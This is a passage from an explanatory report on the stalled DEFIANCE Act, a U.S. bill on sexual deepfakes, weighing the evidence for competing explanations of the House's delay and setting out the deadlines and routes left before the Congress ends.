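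- Hilton's team may have used a broader definition of "sexual," for example one that included bikini images.

The figure of 83 is best treated as an unverified estimate, but Hilton's argument to House leaders doesn't depend much on it. Even by the lower count, some of the people who would vote on the bill are victims themselves, and Ocasio-Cortez and Mace have both said so publicly.

The sites took down members' images quickly, but the American Sunlight Project thought that women without a member of Congress's resources would be unlikely to get such a fast response. A House leader who judged the problem by how easily colleagues had dealt with it would probably underestimate how hard it is for other victims.

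### After Hilton's visit

House leaders had still not scheduled a vote by November 26, according to YAC News. Fight for the Future told supporters that the only obstacle was whether Johnson would bring the bill to the floor. The bill would still have needed enough votes to pass, but Johnson had to take the next step.

The bill was still at the House desk on December 2, fifteen days after Johnson met Hilton. The table lists what people said during the year separately from what happened to the bill.

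| Date in 2026 | Person | Statement | Action on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13 | House officials | None | The House received S. 1837 and held it at the desk |
| Mid-January | Johnson | "Certainly in favor"; leaders had to "find the vote tally" | None |
| January 22 | Ocasio-Cortez | Talks with Johnson were "positive and encouraging"; asked for a quick floor vote | Johnson scheduled no vote |
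| January 22 | Lee | "Very optimistic" that the Judiciary Committee would consider the bill soon | No known hearing or markup followed |
| January 22 | House Republican leadership | Didn't respond to a request for comment | None |
| By July 1 | Lee | Welcomed OpenAI's endorsement | None |
| July | Ocasio-Cortez | "Ask Jim Jordan" | None |
| About July 21 | Johnson | Supported the bill but was unsure of its status in committee | None; S. 1837 stayed at the desk |
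| Reported July 23 | Jordan | "Very important"; "talking to Laurel" | No committee action planned |
| Reported July 23 | Lee | "Growing concern"; wanted a vote | No known discharge petition |
| November 17 | Hilton | Asked Johnson, Scalise and Jordan to act; said her meeting with Johnson had gone very well | None |
| November 17 | Johnson | No known public statement | Met Hilton but announced no vote |
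| December 2 | House leaders | No known public statement | S. 1837 was still at the desk |

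## Explanations for the delay and the evidence for each

House leaders have never said publicly why they haven't held a vote on the DEFIANCE Act. Supporters and journalists have offered explanations, some much better supported than others. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a useful first comparison for judging them because it deals with the same kind of image and the House passed it quickly.

### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the House in 74 days

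The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent on February 13, 2025. On April 8, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the House companion by 49 votes to 1. The House passed the Senate's version under suspension of the rules by 409 to 2 on April 28, 74 days after the Senate had passed it. President Trump signed it on May 19. By December 6, 2026, the DEFIANCE Act had been pending in the House for 327 days, more than four times as long as the House took to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

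The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act 74 days after the Senate did. The committee stage took 54 of those days, and the full House voted 20 days later. In March 2025, the Senate had passed its bill and the House companion was in committee, which is roughly where the DEFIANCE Act has been since January 2026. House leaders waited for the committee to vote even though Trump wanted the bill. According to The Daily Dot, he said that month that he would "use that bill" for himself.

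The two bills differ in several ways that could explain why only one got a vote:

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead senators | Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Dick Durbin (D), Lindsey Graham (R) |
| Lead House members | María Elvira Salazar (R), Madeleine Dean (D) | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D), Laurel Lee (R) |
| First lady | Campaigned for it | No known public position |
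| House committee | Energy and Commerce, which approved it | Judiciary, which has held no known vote |
| Type of law | Criminal penalties and a removal duty for platforms | A right for victims to sue |
| When the House received it | Early in a new Congress | At the start of an election year |

The two bills differ in six ways, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered. Even the difference in sponsors combines party with Ocasio-Cortez's involvement. Republicans led the TAKE IT DOWN Act in both chambers and Democrats led the DEFIANCE Act, so House leaders might have been slow with any bill led by Democrats, whether or not Ocasio-Cortez was one of them. A better test would compare the DEFIANCE Act with a bill that differs in only one respect, such as a Republican-led bill in Jordan's committee that also creates a right to sue.

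The TAKE IT DOWN Act's history is slightly more informative. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, but the bill expired a month later without a House vote. The lead senators and the main provisions were the same both times, so they can't explain why the House acted in 2025. But the House had much more time in 2025, and Melania Trump was by then campaigning for the bill.

The House has had plenty of time to act on the DEFIANCE Act, but she apparently has not helped the bill. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association took the White House discussion in January as a sign that the administration supported it, but hosting a discussion is a much weaker form of support than lobbying the Speaker.

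The DEFIANCE Act may have stalled without anyone setting out to block it. House leaders have many bills to choose from, and perhaps nobody with influence over them pushed hard enough for this one. This explanation would fit the friendly statements and the lack of action, but it would be hard to disprove.

### Denying Ocasio-Cortez a success

The most widely reported explanation is that Republican leaders were "scuttling" the bill to avoid "handing AOC a major legislative victory." Politico's Playbook newsletter reported this on July 23, 2026, citing four unnamed people working closely on the bill, according to Raw Story. One of them said that "everything is aligned for it to pass," except that Republicans "don't want her to have this." Another complained that many people were losing out just to stop "one member of Congress from being able to pass a bill."

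Neither quotation mentions the presidency. Politico reporter Will Steakin made that connection, writing that the bill "would look splashy" on a 2028 résumé.

The timing makes the motive plausible. In April, Axios' *AOC wrestles with left-wing Dems as 2028 decision looms* (2026) reported that Ocasio-Cortez was weighing a presidential run. She told Playbook in July that she was "not ruling out" a run. Days before the Politico report, a poll of the New Hampshire primary put her first among possible Democratic candidates, with 22% to Pete Buttigieg's 21%, according to The Daily Wire. That would have been enough to get Republicans' attention, though a one-point lead so early is a poor predictor of who will win.

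The two outlets that relayed the report describe its central claim differently. Raw Story wrote that House Republican leaders had held up the bill to deny her a win, while The Daily Wire wrote that some Republicans were worried about giving her one. The Daily Wire's version is much weaker, because the worried Republicans might not be the ones who decide which bills get a vote.

There are also reasons to be careful with the four sources:

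- **They probably wanted the bill to pass.** The two quoted above clearly did. Embarrassing Republican leaders in a newsletter that much of Congress reads is one way to put pressure on them.
- **They may not be independent of each other.** People who work on the same bill talk to each other, so all four could have been repeating one conversation.
- **They may have been guessing.** The first quotation sounds like a process of elimination: everything else was ready, so the problem must be Ocasio-Cortez. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't the same as hearing a leader say so.

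The report would be much stronger if one of the four worked for Johnson or Jordan, but neither account of it gives any of their party affiliations.

Lee's comments to Politico are the best support from a named Republican. She said that this shouldn't be a barrier to a vote, without confirming or disputing that such a motive existed.

Neither outlet quotes a denial from a Republican leader. Jordan spoke to Politico for the same report, and The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, had good reason to include a denial if he made one. The lack of a denial slightly supports the claim, but politicians often ignore anonymous accusations, and it's unclear whether anyone asked Jordan or Johnson directly about this one.

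### Ocasio-Cortez's own account

On July 30, a week after the Politico report, Ocasio-Cortez gave a similar explanation on *The Majority Report With Sam Seder*, a left-wing talk show. According to TheWrap's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*, she said people on her team had been told about some of her bills, "This can't move because it has her name on it." She added that a "very vulnerable" Republican majority had even more reason to deny her a win.

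This is more specific than the anonymous quotations because it describes what people told her staff. But she didn't name those people, and she was describing bills that had passed committee unanimously. The DEFIANCE Act has never had a House committee vote, so she must have been referring at least partly to other bills.

She also said this had happened "under both party leaderships." If Democratic leaders held back her bills too, the cause can't simply be Republican worries about 2028. It could be a broader dislike of her among party leaders, as she seemed to argue. She said the political establishment wanted to make a popular movement look "ineffective." That message is useful to someone considering a presidential campaign, so her account needs the same caution as the four sources' accounts.

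The bill's failure in 2024 doesn't show whether Ocasio-Cortez's role explains the current delay. She led the House version then as well, so Republican leaders could have had the same motive. But worries about 2028 probably didn't cause the 2024 failure, because the Senate passed the bill two days after President Biden dropped out of the race, when Republicans had a more urgent election to think about. The House also let the TAKE IT DOWN Act die that year, though Ocasio-Cortez wasn't leading that bill.

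The bill at the Speaker's desk is formally Durbin's, with Graham as his Republican partner, which counts against this explanation. Republican leaders could have passed it, praised Graham and Lee, and held a signing ceremony with Trump. They might still have expected the press to call it Ocasio-Cortez's bill, as many headlines already did. But blocking it also helped her, because she could go on a talk show and accuse Republicans of letting "sexual abusers" run amok.

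The wish to deny her a success probably played some part in the delay. It is the only motive that people close to the bill are known to have described to reporters, and the lead Republican sponsor treated it as a real possibility. The evidence is too indirect to show that this wish was the main reason or that Johnson shared it.

### Inaction in Jordan's committee

Earlier in July, Ocasio-Cortez had pointed to Jordan instead, as Fox News reported.

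The facts behind this explanation are the best documented. H.R. 3562 has been in Jordan's committee for more than 18 months, and he acknowledged in July that no action was planned. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act less than eight weeks after the Senate passed it. House leaders waited for that committee to act, and they may be waiting for Jordan's too.

It's harder to say why Jordan hasn't acted. *Laurel Lee, Paris Hilton Speak in Favor of DEFIANCE Act* (Bakich, 2026) reports that in January Lee hoped the bill's supporters would "find time in the Judiciary Committee," which suggests she saw a scheduling problem. A busy committee can easily explain a delay of a few months, but much less easily one of more than a year on a bill its chairman calls very important. Opposition from the committee's Democrats is also an unlikely reason, since the most senior of them,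 Jamie Raskin, cosponsored the 2024 version.

That leaves at least three possibilities. Jordan may have had objections to the bill that he didn't want to make public. He may have thought other bills mattered more. Or Johnson, Scalise or their staff may have asked him to wait, in which case the committee's inaction resulted from the leaders' decision and was not a separate cause of the delay. Jordan's comment that he was "talking to Laurel" fits all three.

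The committee also can't be the whole explanation, because Johnson could have put S. 1837 to a vote without it. If he badly wanted the bill to pass and was only waiting for Jordan, he would probably have asked Jordan for a date and known the answer when reporters asked about the bill in July. Instead, he was unsure where it stood.

The explanations about Jordan and Ocasio-Cortez are compatible, because the first is about where the House bill stalled and the second is about why nobody in the leadership tried to move it.

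### A crowded floor and a narrow majority

On June 30, 14 conservative House Republicans joined Democrats to defeat a special rule for the annual defense policy bill and a spending bill, according to E&E News' *House chaos scrambles agenda*. They were angry that the Senate hadn't acted on the SAVE America Act, a strict voter ID bill. House leaders put off the week's business until mid-July and started the Independence Day break two days early.

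The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the House had "simply given up" for the second time in two weeks. It quoted Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, who said many of his colleagues "have forgotten how to govern." The House did only a little better three weeks later, when it approved a budget resolution by 216 votes to 214, according to C-SPAN (2026).

No House leader is known to have blamed any of this for the delay to the DEFIANCE Act, but it could have contributed. Leaders who are busy winning over a dozen angry members have less time for other bills. Some holdouts might also have resented passing a Senate bill while the Senate ignored theirs, although that is a guess.

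A narrow majority doesn't explain the delay well, because it mostly affects bills that need a special rule. Almost every Democrat votes against those rules, so a few Republicans can defeat them. The DEFIANCE Act doesn't need a special rule. Under suspension of the rules, it would take 40 minutes of debate and a vote, and Democrats would supply most of the votes. When a special rule fails, the time set aside for the blocked bills becomes free, and a popular bipartisan bill is one of the few things leaders can still pass.

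House leaders had time for the bills they cared about most. *Scalise's Summer Update*, published by Steve Scalise's office on July 27, 2026, celebrates what House Republicans passed in the first half of the year, including the SAVE America Act and bills on border security and the cost of living.

A crowded floor schedule could reasonably explain why the DEFIANCE Act didn't get a vote in late June or early July. It could also explain part of the delay in the fall, when members up for election spent much of their time campaigning. But it can't explain why the House didn't find 40 minutes for the bill in 327 days.

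### Objections to the text

No House member appears to have publicly opposed the bill, though opposition to its contents would be the most ordinary reason for a delay. The only critic Semblen names is Lummis.

The bill's text is probably not the main reason for the delay. Johnson and Jordan have praised the bill without asking for changes, and Lee told Bakich in January that the sponsors had arrived at "a product that everyone is satisfied with," though she also said that a unanimous vote in the House would be "hard to pull off."

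The most likely opponents would be the two Republicans who voted against the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri. Massie worried, among other things, that Trump could enforce that law selectively to threaten his critics, according to The Daily Dot. This concern applies less to the DEFIANCE Act, because victims, rather than the government, would decide whom to sue. Burlison hadn't explained his vote. Two votes can't block a bill brought up under suspension of the rules.

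Some Republicans may still object to the bill privately. Many dislike laws that create new private lawsuits, and Congress has failed for years to pass a general privacy law partly because the parties disagree about letting people sue. A Republican with that concern might prefer to raise it privately with Jordan than to argue publicly against a bill for victims of sexual deepfakes. The comparison with the TAKE IT DOWN Act is consistent with this explanation, since that act gives victims no right to sue.

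But the privacy dispute is mainly about lawsuits against businesses, while the DEFIANCE Act mostly targets people who make and share the images. Groups that worry about censorship also support the bill, including Fight for the Future, which argues that its "specificity" protects online speech.

Objections to the text may have caused the delay in the House, but this is conjecture. It is a better guess than most of the others because somebody raised such objections in the Senate, and they would give Jordan a reason to keep talking to Lee without scheduling anything.

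### The influence of technology companies

The suspicion mostly concerns Elon Musk, who promised on New Year's Day 2026 to support Republicans because "America is toast if the radical left wins." Garcia mentioned this promise alongside the Pentagon's December announcement that it would use Grok. Ocasio-Cortez wasn't surprised by the connection and said, "They're in business together."

Musk had a motive to oppose the DEFIANCE Act, which might expose his company to more lawsuits over Grok's images. Republican leaders also had a reason not to upset him before the midterm elections, because he is a wealthy donor.

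The only evidence for this explanation is a motive. Nobody is known to have reported that Musk or anyone at his companies asked House leaders to stop the bill. His promise came 12 days before the Senate passed the bill, and no Republican senator objected to it. Ocasio-Cortez, who would have had good reason to blame Musk, told the Washington Examiner a week later that technology companies weren't a problem. Lee similarly told Bakich that "we are not getting pushback from Big Tech at this point."

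The words "at this point" matter a little, because companies could have started lobbying against the bill after January. But the best-documented change since then is OpenAI's endorsement of it. Republicans who support the bill also don't necessarily see it as an attack on the industry. In her interview with Garcia, Nancy Mace blamed deepfakes on "the human who's prompting the technology," even though Grok had produced one of her.

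An effort to weaken the bill would probably have left evidence. A company worried about lawsuits would want an exemption for AI developers, and someone in the House would have had to propose it. Companies that lobby Congress must also file quarterly reports listing the issues they lobbied on, often with bill numbers. These reports could show that a company lobbied on the DEFIANCE Act, but not whether it supported or opposed the bill.

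The claim that technology companies caused the delay is conjecture, and most of the evidence is against it. The evidence against it is weakest for Musk's companies, because endorsements of the bill from their rivals OpenAI and Microsoft don't show what Musk's companies want.

### The view that the TAKE IT DOWN Act is enough

Some House members may think that Congress has already dealt with sexual deepfakes and can move on, especially those who voted for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and can tell voters they did.

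The argument that the earlier act is enough appears mainly in statements by people who reject it. According to Mollenkamp, Ocasio-Cortez said at the January press conference, "It is not enough to take down content." Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026) quotes Martone of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, who said the earlier act "is not doing enough to cover this," and identifies images shared in direct messages or emails as a gap.

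No House leader is known to have said that the TAKE IT DOWN Act was enough, though supporters presumably made these points because they expected somebody to say so. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act eight months after Trump signed the earlier act, and no senator objected that a second law was unnecessary.

House leaders could have argued, more cautiously, that Congress should first see how the removal rules worked. Those rules only took effect in May 2026, so this could have justified waiting through the spring, but House leaders didn't make this argument either. This explanation is also conjecture for now, although the earlier act may have made the DEFIANCE Act feel less urgent to members who never thought much about the difference between the two.

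### Saving the bill for a larger package

Congressional leaders sometimes hold back a popular bill so that they can add it to a bigger one and win over members who dislike the rest. At least one bigger bill that could include the DEFIANCE Act was introduced in 2026. In May, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a broad AI bill that would crack down on deepfakes and nonconsensual images, according to his office's *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026). Lieu, who is also an original cosponsor of the DEFIANCE Act, described the AI bill as "based on bipartisan legislation that other members have introduced."

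This shows that a package was possible, but not that House leaders delayed the DEFIANCE Act for one. Lieu is a Democrat and doesn't control the schedule, and the House had already held the Senate bill for four months when news of his bill came out.

Lee's comments in July also count against the idea that House leaders were saving the bill for a package. If they were, they would probably have told Lee, its lead Republican sponsor, and she would have had less reason to speak of "growing concern." Johnson and Jordan would also have had an easy answer for reporters. No source supports this explanation, so it is conjecture.

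### Ranking the explanations

This ranking goes by how good the evidence is that each factor contributed to the delay, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Inaction in Jordan's committee.** Jordan himself confirmed it, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act suggests that House leaders like to wait for a committee. But it doesn't explain why Jordan didn't act or why Johnson didn't go around him.
2. **Denying Ocasio-Cortez a success.** This is the best-supported motive. The evidence is four anonymous people with an interest in the outcome, her own account and Lee's refusal to dismiss the idea.
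3. **A crowded floor and a narrow majority.** The disruption was real, but it can explain weeks of delay at most, and the bill could have passed under a procedure that the rebels couldn't easily block.
4. **Objections to the text.** This is conjecture, though a believable one given Lummis's objection and many Republicans' general dislike of new lawsuits.
5. **The view that the TAKE IT DOWN Act is enough.** This is conjecture. It may have lowered the bill's priority, but no House leader has used the argument.
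6. **Saving the bill for a larger package.** This is conjecture, and Lee's frustration makes it less likely.
7. **The influence of technology companies.** This is conjecture, and both House sponsors contradicted it in January.

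## What happens to the bill when this Congress ends

The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then lapses. The Senate's vote on S. 1837 doesn't carry over, so the new House can't take the bill from the desk and pass it. H.R. 3562 would also lapse in Jordan's committee.

The practical deadline is sooner because the House plans to leave for the holidays. On November 30, Politico reported that Congress had "less than three weeks scheduled" to finish its work, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). Newsroom America's *House and Senate Republicans Split on Shutdown Strategy* (2026), which summarizes USA Today's December 8 coverage, mentions a final week in session before the break. Together, these reports suggest that the last week starts on December 14. That would leave at most eight weekdays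 after December 8, though House leaders could keep members in Washington longer.

### The last day for each route

The dates below assume that the House leaves by December 18. Apart from the first two, they are estimates.

| Route | Last practical date | Would the Senate have to vote again? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent on S. 1837 | Any day the House meets before noon on January 3 | No |
| Suspension of the rules for S. 1837 | Wednesday, December 16 | No |
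| Special rule for S. 1837 | Rules Committee meets by about December 16 | No |
| Judiciary Committee vote on H.R. 3562 | About December 11 | Yes |
| Discharge petition for H.R. 3562 | Filed by late October | Yes |

The petition date comes from counting back the 50 days that the labor petition took. The true date was probably earlier, since breaks don't count toward the waiting periods.

Suspension is still the most realistic route, and the House continues to use it for Senate bills. On December 8, it passed S. 3897, a Senate bill on benefits for public safety officers, by 392 votes to 8, according to Yeas & Nays' *Officer John Barnes and Chief Michael Ansbro Public Safety Officers' Benefit Program* (2026). With 400 members voting, passage required 267 votes, and S. 1837 would need the same number at the same turnout. After December 8, the ordinary days for a suspension vote are December 9,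 14, 15 and 16.

Allowing time for the president's signature makes the deadline only slightly earlier. Once a bill reaches the president, he has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return it. If he does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents him from returning it, in which case the bill dies by pocket veto. For all ten days to fall within this Congress, S. 1837 would have to reach President Trump by December 22.

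But Trump could also sign the bill in January. President Biden signed a Social Security bill on January 5, 2025, two days after the previous Congress ended. The December 22 date would therefore matter only if Trump didn't want to sign the bill, and he isn't known to oppose it.

The House had some unused time earlier in the lame-duck session. On November 18, the day after Johnson met Hilton, House leaders canceled a procedural vote on two Republican bills because 14 Republicans were absent (Rosenberg, 2026, *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*). The House also canceled most of that day's votes and its Friday session (Dupree, 2026, *GOP struggles continue in lame duck session*). The absences needn't have stopped S. 1837. November 18 was a Wednesday, so Johnson could have brought the bill up under suspension that day.

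### The annual defense bill

Supporters could also try to add the text to a must-pass bill. This helps a measure that leaders won't schedule by itself, because members have to accept or reject the larger bill. But this may not get around the committee chairmen. Negotiators on the defense bill usually ask the committee responsible for an unrelated measure whether it agrees to the addition, which here would mean asking Jordan.

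The defense bill is the only must-pass bill of 2026 to which anyone is known to have filed the DEFIANCE Act as an amendment. In June, Durbin and Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, filed two packages of amendments to the Senate's version. The second combined the DEFIANCE Act with the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual abuse material sue companies that host it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Advance Bipartisan Packages in National Defense Authorization Act*. Durbin had also tried to add the DEFIANCE Act to the defense bill in each of the previous two years.

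The amendment was printed in the Congressional Record for June 23, and its second half is titled the "DEFIANCE Act of 2026." That half defines an intimate digital forgery the same way as S. 1837, covers the same conduct and sets the same fixed sums. Filing an amendment only makes it available for a vote. The Senate still had to choose it for debate and adopt it, as Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* noted.

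The package then seems to have been split. On July 14, Josh Hawley's office announced in *Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the STOP CSAM Act was now in the manager's amendment, a set of changes compiled by the senators in charge of the defense bill. The announcement doesn't mention the DEFIANCE Act. Neither does *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026), which warns about the STOP CSAM Act's effect on encrypted messages. The negotiators probably left the DEFIANCE Act out, though it's unclear why.

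The choice is slightly odd if the negotiators were worried about lawsuits against technology companies, because the STOP CSAM Act is much tougher on platforms and states outright that Section 230 doesn't limit the new claims. The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) has no such clause. The negotiators may have given priority to a bill about children, or to one that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved unanimously. The DEFIANCE Act had bypassed that committee.

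Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill on the day of Hawley's announcement because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its version on July 22 with less Democratic support than usual, as Bullis (2026) reported in *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*. That version doesn't include the STOP CSAM Act's provisions allowing lawsuits against platforms, according to the anoni.net community's *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). There are no known reports that it includes the DEFIANCE Act.

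The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new text dated December 8, appears to be the compromise between the two chambers. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a negotiated defense bill. Two of its nine divisions cover water projects and forests, which shows that the negotiators were willing to accept bills that have little to do with defense.

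None of the nine titles refers to deepfakes or online safety. The DEFIANCE Act is short enough to fit into the last division, "Other Matters," but no known report places it there. If it became law this way, trackers would still show S. 1837 as held at the desk, because the text would have passed under another bill's number.

### The funding bill and the other packages

Congress also has to pass a funding bill before government funding runs out on December 11. Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants to combine several large measures in one package, while Johnson wants a narrow bill. The House's text would extend funding to March 19, 2027, and leaves out the other measures that Senate leaders hoped to include, according to *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill* (Rosenberg, 2026). Some House Republicans object to large year-end packages on principle. Press reports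 don't name the DEFIANCE Act as a candidate for Thune's package, so it probably has little chance there either.

Another possible package was a trade between the White House and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican in the Senate. The White House would have supported new online safety rules for children, and Congress would have overridden some state AI laws in return. Axios listed three measures on the safety side:

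- the Kids Online Safety Act
- age verification requirements
- the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI imitations of their voice or likeness

The last is a separate bill from the DEFIANCE Act, which isn't on the list. The trade was also in trouble. Children's safety advocates disliked overriding state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how far to go. The House later passed its own package of online safety bills, which several senators called "toothless," and a Senate committee approved four competing proposals, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The December coverage of Congress's year-end business shows no sign of a deal.

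Ted Lieu's AI bill has provisions on deepfakes, but the announcement from his office doesn't name the DEFIANCE Act. The provisions might include the act's right to sue, a weaker version of it or something else. Lieu avoided the dispute over state AI laws and had the support of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who was preparing his own AI package. Lieu said in May that he wanted to "do something this term," but neither his bill nor Obernolte's package is on Politico's list of year-end priorities.

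### What the November election changes

Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers in November, Rosenberg reported. NBC News, quoted in Political Wire's *Republican Hopes Fade for One Last Party-Line Bill* (2026), reported that Democrats would take control of Congress on January 3. House Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries of New York for Speaker.

If the new House elects Jeffries speaker, he will control the schedule, as Johnson does now. A Democrat will also replace Jordan as chair of the Judiciary Committee. That could well be Raskin, who cosponsored the 2024 bill. Democrats could then pass the bill under a special rule without any Republican votes, and supporters would need a discharge petition only if Democratic leaders refused to act.

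Passing the bill would be harder in the Senate. Democrats will control the schedule there, but any Republican senator can still block a request for unanimous consent, as Lummis did in 2024. Supporters would then need 60 votes to end debate, plus several days of floor time. If some Republicans do want to deny Ocasio-Cortez a success before 2028, they could still do it in the Senate. The president could also veto the bill.

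Democratic control does not guarantee a House vote either. Ocasio-Cortez has said that leaders of both parties held back her bills. A new majority will also have many other plans, and Roll Call reported in November that Jeffries was making an immigration bill a high priority.

No incoming leader is known to have promised a vote on the DEFIANCE Act. The closest thing to a promise is a general plan for AI laws. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said in March that the commission's job was to prepare a "legislative agenda." He didn't mention the DEFIANCE Act in those remarks. Semblen counts 121 members-elect who aren't yet in Congress, and none is on record about the bill.

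The result arguably gives Republicans a reason to act in December. If they let S. 1837 lapse, Democrats can pass it next year and remind voters that Republicans didn't. There is no evidence that Johnson sees it this way, and outgoing leaders may not want to spend their last days on a Democrat's bill.

### Which sponsors will be left

Neither of the bill's lead senators will be in the next Congress. Graham had died by July 13, when the Senate considered a resolution honoring him, according to the Congressional Record. Durbin retires in January. At a hearing on November 17, he said he had "a few weeks left" in the Senate and hoped the defense bill would pass with its child safety provisions, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

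Losing Durbin may matter more than losing a name on the bill, since he led the effort to pass it in both Congresses.

Hawley would be an obvious Republican to take Graham's place. He sponsored both versions of the DEFIANCE Act and worked with Durbin on the STOP CSAM Act, and his term runs until 2031. But he has pushed hard for lawsuits against platforms, and adding them to the DEFIANCE Act could revive the argument Lummis made in 2024. Grassley is another possibility, since he filed the June amendment with Durbin. Neither is known to have agreed to lead the bill.

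Lee's term, like every House member's, ends on January 3, so she can lead the bill again only if she won reelection. Even with a Democratic majority, passing the bill under suspension of the rules would require many Republican votes, which are easier to find with a Republican sponsor.

### Starting again in 2027

A restart would normally go like this:

1. A senator and a House member introduce the bill again, on or after January 3. They can reuse the text of S. 1837, but the bills get new numbers and every cosponsor has to sign on again.
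2. The House and Senate send the bills to committee, probably to the two Judiciary Committees as before.
3. The committees hold hearings and markups, or leaders take the bills to the floor without them. The Senate took the second course in both 2024 and 2026.
4. Both chambers pass the same text.
5. The president signs the bill, lets it become law without his signature or vetoes it.

The House could go first this time, which would probably help because the bill would then only need to pass the Senate, where nobody objected in January 2026. The new Congress may also get an early must-pass bill. If the House's funding plan becomes law, money for most agencies will run out again on March 19, about 11 weeks after Democrats take over.

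Fight for the Future says supporters would be "forced to start all over." They would still have a finished text and the endorsements they have collected, but they would certainly lose time. How much time they lose depends on which precedent the new Congress follows.

The DEFIANCE Act's sponsors reintroduced it 138 days after the new Congress began in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 237 days later. At that pace, the Senate would pass the next version in mid-January 2028, at the start of a presidential election year, and the House might still not have voted.

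A reintroduced bill can move much faster. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also lapsed in January 2025 but became law 136 days into the next Congress. At the same pace, the DEFIANCE Act would become law by May 19, 2027. However, the TAKE IT DOWN Act had Melania Trump's help, and both of its lead senators were still in office.
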